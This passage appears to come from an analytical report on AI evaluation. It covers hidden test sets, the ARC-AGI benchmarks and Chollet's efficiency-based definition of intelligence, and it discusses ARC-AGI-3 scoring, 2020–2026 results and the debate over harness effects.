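Outsiders can't inspect hidden tasks for mistakes. A puzzle might have two reasonable answers, or the examiners might have recorded the wrong one, and a model would then lose points for a correct solution. Procgen's developers believed that more than 99% of its levels were solvable but could not guarantee that all were. Outsiders can check those levels, however, because the generator is public.

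The ARC Prize Foundation uses human testers to guard against such faults. According to Chollet and colleagues, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and between them they solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the Foundation kept only those that at least two of them had solved independently. This is good evidence that the puzzles can be solved, but outsiders have to trust the Foundation's account of the testing.

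Repeated testing also makes hidden sets less reliable, even when nobody sees the tasks. Suppose a team submits 100 versions of a program to a test of 120 puzzles, and each version has a 50% chance of solving any given puzzle. If the versions' successes are independent, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points around 50%, and the best version will typically score about 61%. A team that keeps that version will seem to have made progress, but the version would score about 50% on a fresh set of puzzles because its higher score was due to luck.

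This is a practical concern because 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions to the Foundation's 2025 competition, about ten per team. Scoring the final result on separate private puzzles removes most of the advantage of lucky provisional scores. The protection weakens if the examiners reuse the final set for several years, because entrants can learn from earlier results which methods work on it. Competitions in 2020 and 2024 both used private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. GVGAI avoided this reuse by using new games for every event.

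Commercial models attract the most public attention, but the Foundation tests them on semi-private tasks, which are less secure than the fully private ones. Testing these models on the fully private tasks would mean sending those tasks to the companies too. A company could instead submit its model to run on the Foundation's computers, as GVGAI entrants did with their programs, but it would then have to hand over a valuable product.

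### Did hidden tests come from games?

Machine learning researchers routinely divide their data into a training set and a test set. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues present their split between training levels and test levels as a standard practice that reinforcement learning had neglected. They name the Sonic benchmark, which three of them had worked on and which was the basis of OpenAI's 2018 contest, as their most direct inspiration. Hiding new levels of a known game therefore came from ordinary machine learning, partly through a contest built around a single game series.

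Procgen has a clearer link to multi-game contests. Two of its games, Miner and Leaper, draw on a 2018 study by Justesen and colleagues, who used GVGAI's software to generate levels and found that agents overfitted to them. Rodriguez Torrado and Togelius, both involved in GVGAI, co-wrote that study. Miner and Leaper are based on the commercial games Boulder Dash and Frogger, as are two of the GVGAI games in the earlier comparison of learning and planning. The Procgen team named the 2018 study as a source for their design, which meets the standard for inheritance, but only for two of the 16 games.

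The case is weaker for ARC. Chollet took the principle that tasks should be unknown to the test-taker from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, where examiners assume that people have not practised for an intelligence test. He knew of GVGAI, which he praised for testing programs on unseen games, and he thanked Togelius for comments on a draft. But ARC uses none of GVGAI's games or code, and commenting on a draft is much less than helping to design the test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which returned to unseen games in 2026, cites no multi-game contest.

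Long before ARC, game contests hid whole tasks from developers, a stronger safeguard than the usual practice of hiding new examples of a known task. Chollet recognised these contests as a precedent, but the evidence suggests he arrived at the same safeguard mainly in another way.

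## Practice and prior knowledge: measuring how efficiently a skill is learned

A high score on a hidden task can come from fast learning, from years of simulated play on similar tasks, or from knowledge that developers built in. Some researchers have tried to separate fast learning from the other causes by capping practice. In 2019 Chollet went further and proposed judging a system by how much skill it gains relative to the knowledge and practice it uses.

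### Atari in two hours

The usual 200 million frames of practice on an Atari game take about 926 hours to play at 60 frames a second. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) allowed only 100,000 decisions per game, on 26 games. The agent repeats each decision for four frames, so it sees 400,000 frames, which take 1 hour and 51 minutes to play. Other researchers adopted the limit and called the test Atari 100k. DeepMind's human reference player had practised each game for about two hours, so the limit gives a program roughly the same practice time as a person.

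With so little play, an agent has to learn more from each frame. Kaiser and colleagues' agent, SimPLe, learned to predict the next screen and then practised mostly on its own predictions. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), by Ye, Liu and colleagues, introduced EfficientZero, which extends MuZero by also comparing the internal state it predicted with the one it computes from the next screen. This lets it learn from a frame even when nobody scores. Its mean human-normalised score was about 190% and its median a little above 100%. Ye and colleagues describe this as close to what DQN achieved with 500 times as much play.

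That is a large improvement, but a cap on frames limits only some of the things that can raise a score. An agent can still train on the same stored frames many times, and researchers can spend years tuning their methods on the same 26 public games.

The human player also brings a lifetime of experience. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues changed the appearance of a simple platform game so that people could no longer recognise things such as ladders and dangerous objects by sight. Players finished the original game in about two minutes, but took over 20 minutes when some of these cues were removed. Much of a person's advantage in the first two hours of an Atari game may therefore come from prior knowledge rather than faster learning.

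### Eighteen hours with Sonic

OpenAI's 2018 Retro Contest limited practice in a different way. The benchmark behind it had 58 levels from the Sonic the Hedgehog games, 47 for training and 11 for testing, but OpenAI decided the contest on separate secret levels. Entrants could train on the published levels for as long as they liked. On each secret level, their program could then make one million decisions, or about 18 hours of game time.

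A program earned up to 9,000 points for getting through a level and up to 1,000 for finishing quickly. OpenAI averaged the points over every attempt in the 18 hours, including the early ones, so learning slowly lowered a program's score even if it eventually mastered the level. Schaul and colleagues had instead proposed an unscored period of exploration, in which a program would not lose points for practicing within the time limit.

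The winning team, Dharmaraja, averaged 4,692 points. People had averaged about 7,400 on the benchmark's own test levels after an hour on each. The contest used different levels, so the size of the gap is approximate. Dharmaraja's program had already trained on the published levels, and its score did not account for that training. The contest measured how fast a well-prepared program adapts to a new level of a familiar game. A language model's preparation is much larger and covers far more subjects, so leaving it out of the score matters even more.

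### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argued that developers can make a system as skilled as they want at a known task by supplying enough prior knowledge, which he calls priors, or enough training data. IBM's engineers supplied prior knowledge for Deep Blue, a practice Pell had warned about in 1992. With enough of either priors or data, a system improves at the task without getting better at handling anything new.

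His account also explains why chess once looked like a good test. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed some of them, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a chess program would need these abilities too, but Deep Blue played well without most of them.

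Schaul and colleagues had objected to critics who stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it. Chollet thinks the critics have a point, because the intelligence involved belonged to the programmers. In his view, a single task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

He made a related objection to suites of tasks such as the Arcade Learning Environment, GLUE and SuperGLUE. They test many skills, but developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for each one. Adding more known tasks therefore tests more skills but still does not measure the ability to acquire new ones. He accepted that such suites are useful for other purposes, and he welcomed the growing interest in how much data agents need on Atari and in Minecraft. He treated General Video Game AI (GVGAI) more favourably because its games were unseen.

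Chollet's harshest criticism was of the big laboratories' matches against champions at Go, StarCraft and Dota 2. The laboratories presented these matches as progress toward general AI, although each one measured skill at only one game. Chollet said in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games.

The criticism fits Agent57, which appeared a few months later and needed 78 billion frames to pass the human reference on its last Atari game. But Atari research aimed at skill with almost unlimited practice also contributed to a method that needs very little, which partly answers the criticism. EfficientZero, which learns from two hours of play, is a modified version of MuZero, which practised for the equivalent of ten years.

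### A definition based on efficiency

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Legg and Hutter's formula, which Schaul and colleagues had started from, has no term for what the agent knew beforehand.

In simplified form, each task contributes

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

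The full formula averages this over tasks and over possible courses of training, and weights each task by how much people value it. Apart from skill, the terms depend on the length of the shortest program that can solve the task:

- Skill is the level of performance that the system reaches.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the practice material does not already supply. It is close to 0 if the simplest program that fits the practice examples also handles the test.
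- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice. Seeing the same thing again adds nothing if the system already knows it.

Suppose that two programs each complete 80% of the levels in a new game. Both start with little relevant knowledge (0.1) and face the same generalisation difficulty (0.5), but the first learns from much less experience (0.1) than the second (0.7). The numbers are invented, and the results are

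0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 2.0

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5

The two programs would tie on a leaderboard, but Chollet's measure rates the first four times as high as the second. A third program might practise as little as the first but start with most of the solution built in (priors of 0.7). It would score 0.5, the same as the second. The second program's score is probably too high, because its extra practice is likely to have covered more of the situations in the test. If that halved the generalisation difficulty, its score would fall to 0.25.

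Other writers have accepted the idea without treating this formula as final. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the definition as the speed of learning a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it requires, and notes that researchers could quantify these terms in other ways. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that learning skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. For example, a slow learner who eventually becomes a great mathematician might rate below someone who quickly becomes competent and then stops improving.

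Efficiency also depends on the range of tasks. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when the goal is the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is broad but specialised, and that test designers have to specify the range of tasks a test covers. For his own test, he chose tasks that make sense to people.

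### From the formula to coloured grids

ARC-AGI turns the definition into a test without calculating the formula. In the format Chollet and colleagues describe, each puzzle shows at least two example pairs of input and output grids, usually about three, and then a new input grid. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each square has one of ten colours. The test-taker has two attempts to produce the matching output, and an answer counts only if every square is right.

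In one of the public training puzzles, each input is a 3-by-3 grid in which some squares are black and the rest share one colour. Each output is a 9-by-9 grid divided into nine blocks, one for each square of the input. A block contains a copy of the whole input if its square is coloured, and is entirely black otherwise. In the first example, seven squares are orange, so the output contains seven copies. After five examples, the test-taker receives a new 3-by-3 grid and has to fill in all 81 squares of the output.

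*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the research blog of the technology company Cognizant, mentions other puzzles in which objects fall as if under gravity or everything disappears except the largest structure. ARC puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple counting and the difference between inside and outside. Children typically have it before the age of four.

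The format therefore tries to hold each term of the formula steady, with varying success.

| Term | What ARC does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Requires an exact answer within two attempts | Gives no credit for a nearly correct grid |
| Generalisation difficulty | Uses a different rule for every puzzle | Does not measure how different the rules are |
| Priors | Needs only Core Knowledge | Cannot stop a system from bringing more |
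| Experience | Gives a few examples of each rule | Does not limit earlier practice |

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the format but made the puzzles harder, partly because the first set was vulnerable to brute force. According to the Foundation's report on its 2024 competition, the entries to a 2020 contest together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by trying huge numbers of possible rules. The new puzzles more often combine several rules or change the rule according to context. In some, a shape acts as a symbol, for example by indicating which colour to use elsewhere. Chollet and colleagues also evened out the distribution of difficulty.

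### ARC scores from 2020 to 2026

The winner of the 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Progress was slow until 2024, when the best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5%. The leading programs used test-time training, meaning they further trained a neural network on the examples in each puzzle before answering it. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

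Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC won the 2025 competition with 24.03%, and the second and third teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%. No team claimed the Grand Prize. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own and 54% with a harness from the company Poetiq, which is software around the model that made it check and revise its answers repeatedly. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

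The competition caught up when ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on 4 December. The top private score on ARC-AGI-2 was 91.25%, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen achieved it with the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian non-profit, using open-source AI and no internet connection. Four of the 3,543 teams passed 85%, a threshold nobody had reached before. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the same scores and calls the test effectively saturated.

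| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 20% | – |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-1, private | 55.5% | – |
| December 2024 | Early o3 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computation | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
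| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | above 90% | – |
| December 2026 | Chen and Fields Model | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | – |

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues had predicted part of this. They judged that engineering was now the main obstacle to the accuracy needed for the Grand Prize, while closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas. The prediction about accuracy proved correct within eleven months, but the one about efficiency is harder to check because it depends on what counts as efficiency.

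### Cost is a different kind of efficiency

The chart on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows each system's score against its cost per task, a relationship the Foundation calls a key measure of efficiency. Poetiq's harness added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score but made each puzzle about 38 times as expensive. The number of tokens a model writes while reasoning can differ even more. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

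Cost per puzzle measures how cheaply a system uses its abilities, while Chollet's definition concerns how little practice and prior knowledge it needed to acquire them. His 2019 paper discusses efficiency in computation, time and energy separately from the main formula. Cost per puzzle normally leaves out what a model learned before the test. It also falls when chips improve or a company cuts its prices, even if the model has learned nothing new.

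For *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger wrote pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge by hand. Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network and searches for the rule that describes each puzzle most compactly. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, several thousand times less than NVARC. In Chollet's terms, much of that saving comes from priors that Case and Danger supplied, so a chart of cost would overstate how efficiently the program learns. ARC allows Core Knowledge, but people who write it into a program can first look at hundreds of public puzzles and choose the version that suits those puzzles.

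### Comparing systems by what they brought

The systems that have attempted ARC differ greatly in how much preparation they get. CompressARC is at one extreme, a network with only 76,000 parameters that starts from scratch on each puzzle and sees no others. Its designers did build in some knowledge of grids, such as that a rule usually still works when colours are swapped.

| System | Material it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
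|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | The puzzle it is solving | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's model | About 1,000 ARC puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's model | ARC puzzles and altered copies of them | about 76% | about 17% |
| GPT-5.6 | Large-scale pretraining | above 90% | above 90% |

Some of these scores come from public puzzles, so small differences mean little. Overall, accuracy rises with the amount of training material, as one would expect from Chollet's argument. This does not show that GPT-5.6 learns less efficiently than CompressARC, because GPT-5.6's pretraining also taught it to write software and answer medical questions, and nobody knows how much of that material helps with coloured grids.

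The small models come closest to the comparison Chollet wanted. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* treats ARC as a test of how much a network can learn from limited data, and excludes language models and large amounts of generated puzzles. Vakde considers the benchmark still unsaturated under those conditions. His model trains for an hour and a half on one graphics card. Cognizant's model, also without general pretraining, scored much higher after a little over four hours of training and testing on a more powerful chip.

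Part of the difference may come from better learning. But Cognizant's researchers also, in effect, gave the network more prior knowledge by designing it around two-dimensional grids and training it on altered versions of the examples. Separating the two explanations would require training both networks on the same puzzles with the same alterations.

### Can anyone count a language model's prior knowledge?

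Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly for a real system because, like Legg and Hutter's, it depends on the shortest program for a task. ARC scores do not estimate it either. In 2019 Chollet acknowledged, among other weaknesses, that ARC does not quantify generalisation difficulty and that nobody had yet established what a high score would predict about a system's other abilities. He used the formula to derive guidelines for a fair test, and those guidelines can be useful even though nobody can calculate the formula exactly.

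Prior knowledge is the hardest part to estimate for a language model. Pretraining can count as experience, if the measurement starts with the untrained network, or as prior knowledge, if it starts at the first puzzle. Either way, it belongs in the denominator. But the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much relevant information the model was trained on. Most of the text in GPT-3's pretraining, for example, presumably had nothing to do with moving coloured squares.

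ARC tries to avoid this problem by using puzzles that require only Core Knowledge. Knowing French or contract law doesn't help a system solve such puzzles, so the examiners don't need to account for that knowledge. This works well for factual knowledge, but it fails when a developer has trained the model on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles.

Chollet and colleagues accept in their 2026 report that the problem remains. They write that current AI systems' reasoning depends on how well the model's knowledge covers a subject, and that the field needs methods to separate the two. They add that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way. The platform game that Dubey and colleagues altered suggests that the difference is smaller than this implies, because people took about ten times as long when familiar cues were removed. They could still finish the game, though, and had no chance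 to practise on thousands of similar ones first.

Researchers could measure the effect of practice without counting everything a model knows. They could train copies of one model on different numbers of ARC-like puzzles and plot how the score on hidden puzzles rises with that number, as Cobbe and colleagues did with CoinRun levels. A system that needs fewer puzzles to reach the same score learns more efficiently, at least for that kind of puzzle. Only the developers could run this experiment on the largest models, and it would be expensive.

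The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* reward more than accuracy. Judges award the $275,000 Grand Prize to the best write-up of a solution, using six equally weighted criteria, and entrants must publish their work. Outsiders can therefore examine what a winning program learned from, which they cannot do for most commercial models. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation changed the scoring. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score now depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a person.

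## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games as a test of language models

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The test-taker has to act to get any information, whereas in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 the test-taker sees all of a puzzle's examples at once. ARC-AGI-3 brought unseen games back into the testing of general AI more than five years after the last entry to the learning track of General Video Game AI (GVGAI).

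### One game from the first frame to the last level

One of the public games is called ls20. The Foundation labels every game with four characters because a descriptive name might give away the goal. A person who opens ls20 sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. A language model receives the same grid as 4,096 colour numbers, with a list of the actions it may take. Neither is told what the colours represent or how to win.

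Each game offers some of seven possible actions: five keys, an undo command, and selecting a cell by its coordinates. The player tries one and receives the next frame, or several frames if the move sets off an animation. Nothing changes between turns, so there is no time pressure. The player can work out what a key does by comparing the frames before and after a move. Mistakes can matter, since the first level of ls20 gives the player only three lives.

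That first level is a tutorial without words. It is easy enough that random key presses win it about once in 355 attempts, and winning it gives the player the first firm evidence of the goal. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far. Every game has at least six levels and several mechanics, because the design rules discourage games that only make one idea bigger or harder. Later levels can also take many more actions. In vc33, another public game, the first level takes fewer than five and the sixth about 50. A player solves a game by completing its last level, and people who did so in the Foundation's tests took a median of 8.1 minutes.

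### How the Foundation builds and checks the games

The Foundation set up its own game studio, where a developer usually works on three or four games at once. Colleagues review a written concept before anyone builds it, and the developer then tests a prototype on the team and finally on the public. The commercial game engine Unity was too slow, so the studio replaced it with its own engine, designed to run at 1,000 frames per second or more.

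As in the earlier ARC tests, players should need only Core Knowledge. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures of things like keys and flowers, and they never use green to mean "go". Dubey and colleagues had shown how much people rely on such cues when they altered a platform game.

Each game must also differ from the others. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the studio checked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solution programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. For example, two games with 300-line solutions would probably be too similar if a single program of 300 lines or fewer could solve both.

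This check is lenient. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest solution to either. If the separate programs are already as short as possible, the joint program can reach the 50% mark only if they are equally long and one program of that length solves both games. Two games that share most of their mechanics could therefore pass. Real programs are somewhat longer than necessary, which makes the check a little stricter, but it mainly catches near-copies. It also compares the games only with one another, although the design rules require them to differ from existing video games too.

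Automated players then press keys at random for up to a million steps, and they must not complete any level after the tutorial. The studio also maps levels as graphs, where each point is a game state and each arrow is an action that leads to another state. It can use a graph to calculate, or at least bound, how often random play would win. Random play may win at most once in 10,000 attempts, with some tolerance for lucky wins on tutorial levels such as the one in ls20.

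Checks like these guard against winning by blind search. In a preview contest in summer 2025, the best program scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried as many of those actions as possible to find a winning combination. A program that played at random once finished first in GVGAI's learning track.

### Tests on people

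The Foundation recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, of which 135 made it into the final test. The 90-minute sessions took place in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had no instructions specific to the games and only one attempt at each, though they could restart the current level. They were asked to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and had to stop after 30.

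Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The Foundation bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games on this result. The claim doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all, since a game that eight of the ten people failed could still qualify. Six or more people did solve many of the games, but Alberto's statement that humans reliably score above 90% goes further than this evidence.

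### Scoring by the number of actions

A player of an unfamiliar game uses up time, computation and information, and takes risks. The Foundation made what it calls the "opinionated decision" to reduce all of these to action efficiency, which depends on how many actions the player needs to complete a level on first contact. Reasoning between moves costs nothing. The score for a completed level is

(human actions / system's actions)²

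For a level that takes a human 10 actions, this gives:

| System's actions | Ratio | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 14 | 0.71 | 51% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1% |

The last row does not occur in official tests because the Foundation, to save money, stops a system after about five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since such slow play would earn at most 4% on the level anyway. That is true for the level itself, but levels come in a fixed order, so a stopped system also loses the chance to play the later ones.

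The human reference is the median among only the people who completed that level. If an even number finished, it is the slower of the two middle players, so with four or five finishers it is the third-fastest. On a hard final level, only two people might finish, and the reference would then be the slower one.

These rules come from the revised version of the paper, dated 20 April 2026. Under the original rules, which The Decoder described in March, the reference was the second-best of ten players, and a system gained nothing by beating it. The revision made the reference easier to match and added a bonus for using fewer actions than people do, capped so that one accidental shortcut can't dominate the result.

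Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, which the paper uses as its example, the first level has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. Suppose a system completes three levels. It reaches the cap on the first, takes twice as many actions as people on the second, and matches them on the third. If the cap is 115%, its score for the game is

(1 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 31%

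Each game's score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15, or 40%, so the bonus can't make up for unfinished levels. The final score is the average over all games.

The paper is inconsistent about the cap. According to its text, a level can score up to 115%, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. The difference is only one percentage point in the example above, but it matters more near the top of the scale. A system that reaches the cap on the first four levels can score 100% for the game while using about 20% more actions than people on the fifth under the text's cap, or about 68% more under the formula's.

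### What a harness carries from one move to the next

Each move in a game is a separate request to the language model, and the harness selects which information from earlier moves to include. It can't include everything, because 100 frames contain more than 400,000 colour numbers.

At launch, the Foundation planned to run its official tests without a harness. It told every model, in the same short prompt, that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. The prompt also included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A model could therefore leave itself notes, but it had to infer that they would be useful. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation later reworded the prompt to invite such notes explicitly.

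By September the Foundation was reporting results with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes what they store:

- The Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep during a game.
- The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets long, it uses compaction, which condenses earlier material so that the model can keep using it.

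With the Standard harness, the model has to rely on written notes, while the adapter also lets it continue its earlier reasoning.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% under the revised rules. In the March version of the results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had led with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 had scored 0.25%. These differences mean very little. If every game has five levels, completing a single tutorial level as efficiently as a person adds about 0.12 percentage points to the average over the 55 semi-private games, so a score of 0.50% is equivalent to completing roughly four tutorial levels that efficiently.

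The table shows the main results that followed. The first score column includes the launch set-up, which worked much like the Standard harness.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Launch set-up or Standard harness | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
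| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7%, harness not named |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 5 scored 30.16%, almost four times the previous record. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it also completed five public games that no model had beaten. The Foundation had time to test it only at its "high" reasoning setting, so it may be capable of a higher score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before.

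GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. With the Standard harness, more reasoning raised its score and lowered its cost. It scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost less because the model finished games in fewer moves and so made fewer requests. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost $18,817.

Faisal reported the Standard scores for Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra after the Foundation announced its 2026 competition results on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* had already listed these models in October and November, with one score each. That list supports Faisal's higher figures for Argon and GPT-6.2, but his report is the only source for the Standard scores.

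OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. That soon became a fair description for the strongest models with preserved reasoning. By late November, only about 2.5 percentage points separated the best and fifth-best listed scores. But scores on the Standard harness still ranged widely, and weaker models remained far behind. Grok 4.7, for example, scored 10%, and a DeepSeek model released in October scored 5.8%.

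The Foundation also ran a competition for open-source programs on the fully private games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the Fields Model Initiative finished 1.40 points behind in a field of 4,923 teams, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Nobody claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize. ARC Prize reported that Tufa Labs had also won a milestone prize in June with "The Duck", a small language model that plays by writing and running code. The winning programs can run offline. Their scores aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models, because the commercial models played different hidden games and competition entrants could design their whole program around ARC-AGI-3.

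### Does the harness or the model earn the score?

The argument about harnesses began before GPT-6 Astra. After Opus 5 took the record in July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol could score 38.3% instead of its official 7.8% if the settings for retaining its reasoning and for compaction were switched on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also quotes Chollet, who welcomed OpenAI's progress on how best to test its models and acknowledged a "potential parity issue" when companies use different settings. He considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

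*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, is more critical of Astra's result. It cites a run with the adapter in which the model scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than the same model scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. On games solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the runs with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

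This is strong evidence that Astra benefited more from better memory than from extra reasoning. If the setting turned hidden reasoning off, there was little reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit in that run probably came from keeping more of the conversation. But good memory isn't enough for every model to score well. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help in July and scored about 60 points lower than Astra, although OpenAI ran that test itself, so the comparison is rough.

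The Standard harness gives a cleaner comparison between the two models. On it, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. The adapter added another 37 points, bringing Astra to 99.9%. Many reports compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, and so credited the model with both gains. TNW criticised this comparison and noted that it had made the same mistake.

Whether the adapter counts as unfair help depends on what the test is for. In March the Foundation objected to harnesses because people could put their own knowledge of the games into them, and the test would then measure the designers' intelligence, as Pell had feared. Preserving a model's own reasoning adds no knowledge of the games, and human players don't forget what they were thinking after every move. The adapter score is therefore a reasonable measure of what a system can do under good conditions. It is less suitable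 for ranking companies, because part of the difference may come from how well each company manages memory. The ranking does change with the set-up. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead in the listed scores.

The Foundation's objection applies more clearly to harnesses that outsiders build for these particular games. In one early experiment, researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at only three public games. It let a model search its full history of frames and moves by running Python code. The Foundation then tested the harness on the full public set. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

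The Foundation concluded that such harnesses help on games their designers have seen but not on new ones, and The Decoder described TR87 as a known environment. But TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with. If it really was new to them, the harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another, which suggests that it was useful but unreliable. The result better supports another of the Foundation's conclusions, that the format is not what holds models back, at least on TR87. Opus 4.6 could nearly master that game with the right tools, so it could evidently read the frames and send valid moves.

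Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went much further. Their harness, Schema, has a model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. In effect, the model has to build the simulator that GVGAI's planning track supplied. They report 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, compared with 13.33% without Schema. The Foundation has not verified this result, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones. The procedure was also generous, because they reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger setting or model and kept the better score.

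Some of this work may no longer require a special harness. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. The Foundation had predicted that models would absorb the best general ideas from harnesses, as they had with writing out a chain of reasoning. Developers may also have trained their models on games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation regards this as another form of overfitting, but comparing a model's results across harnesses can't reveal it, because the model's training is the same in each case.

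### Objections to the human comparison

The original reference was the second-best of ten players, and critics objected that an ordinary person might do badly on a test meant to represent human ability. Under the March rules, someone who took 15 actions where the reference player took 10 would have scored 44% on that level. The April revision mostly answers this objection by using the median player among those who finished the level. Because it still leaves out everyone who failed, the reference describes people who can play the game rather than people in general. A similar question arose about the Atari reference players, though the Foundation used hundreds of people instead of one.

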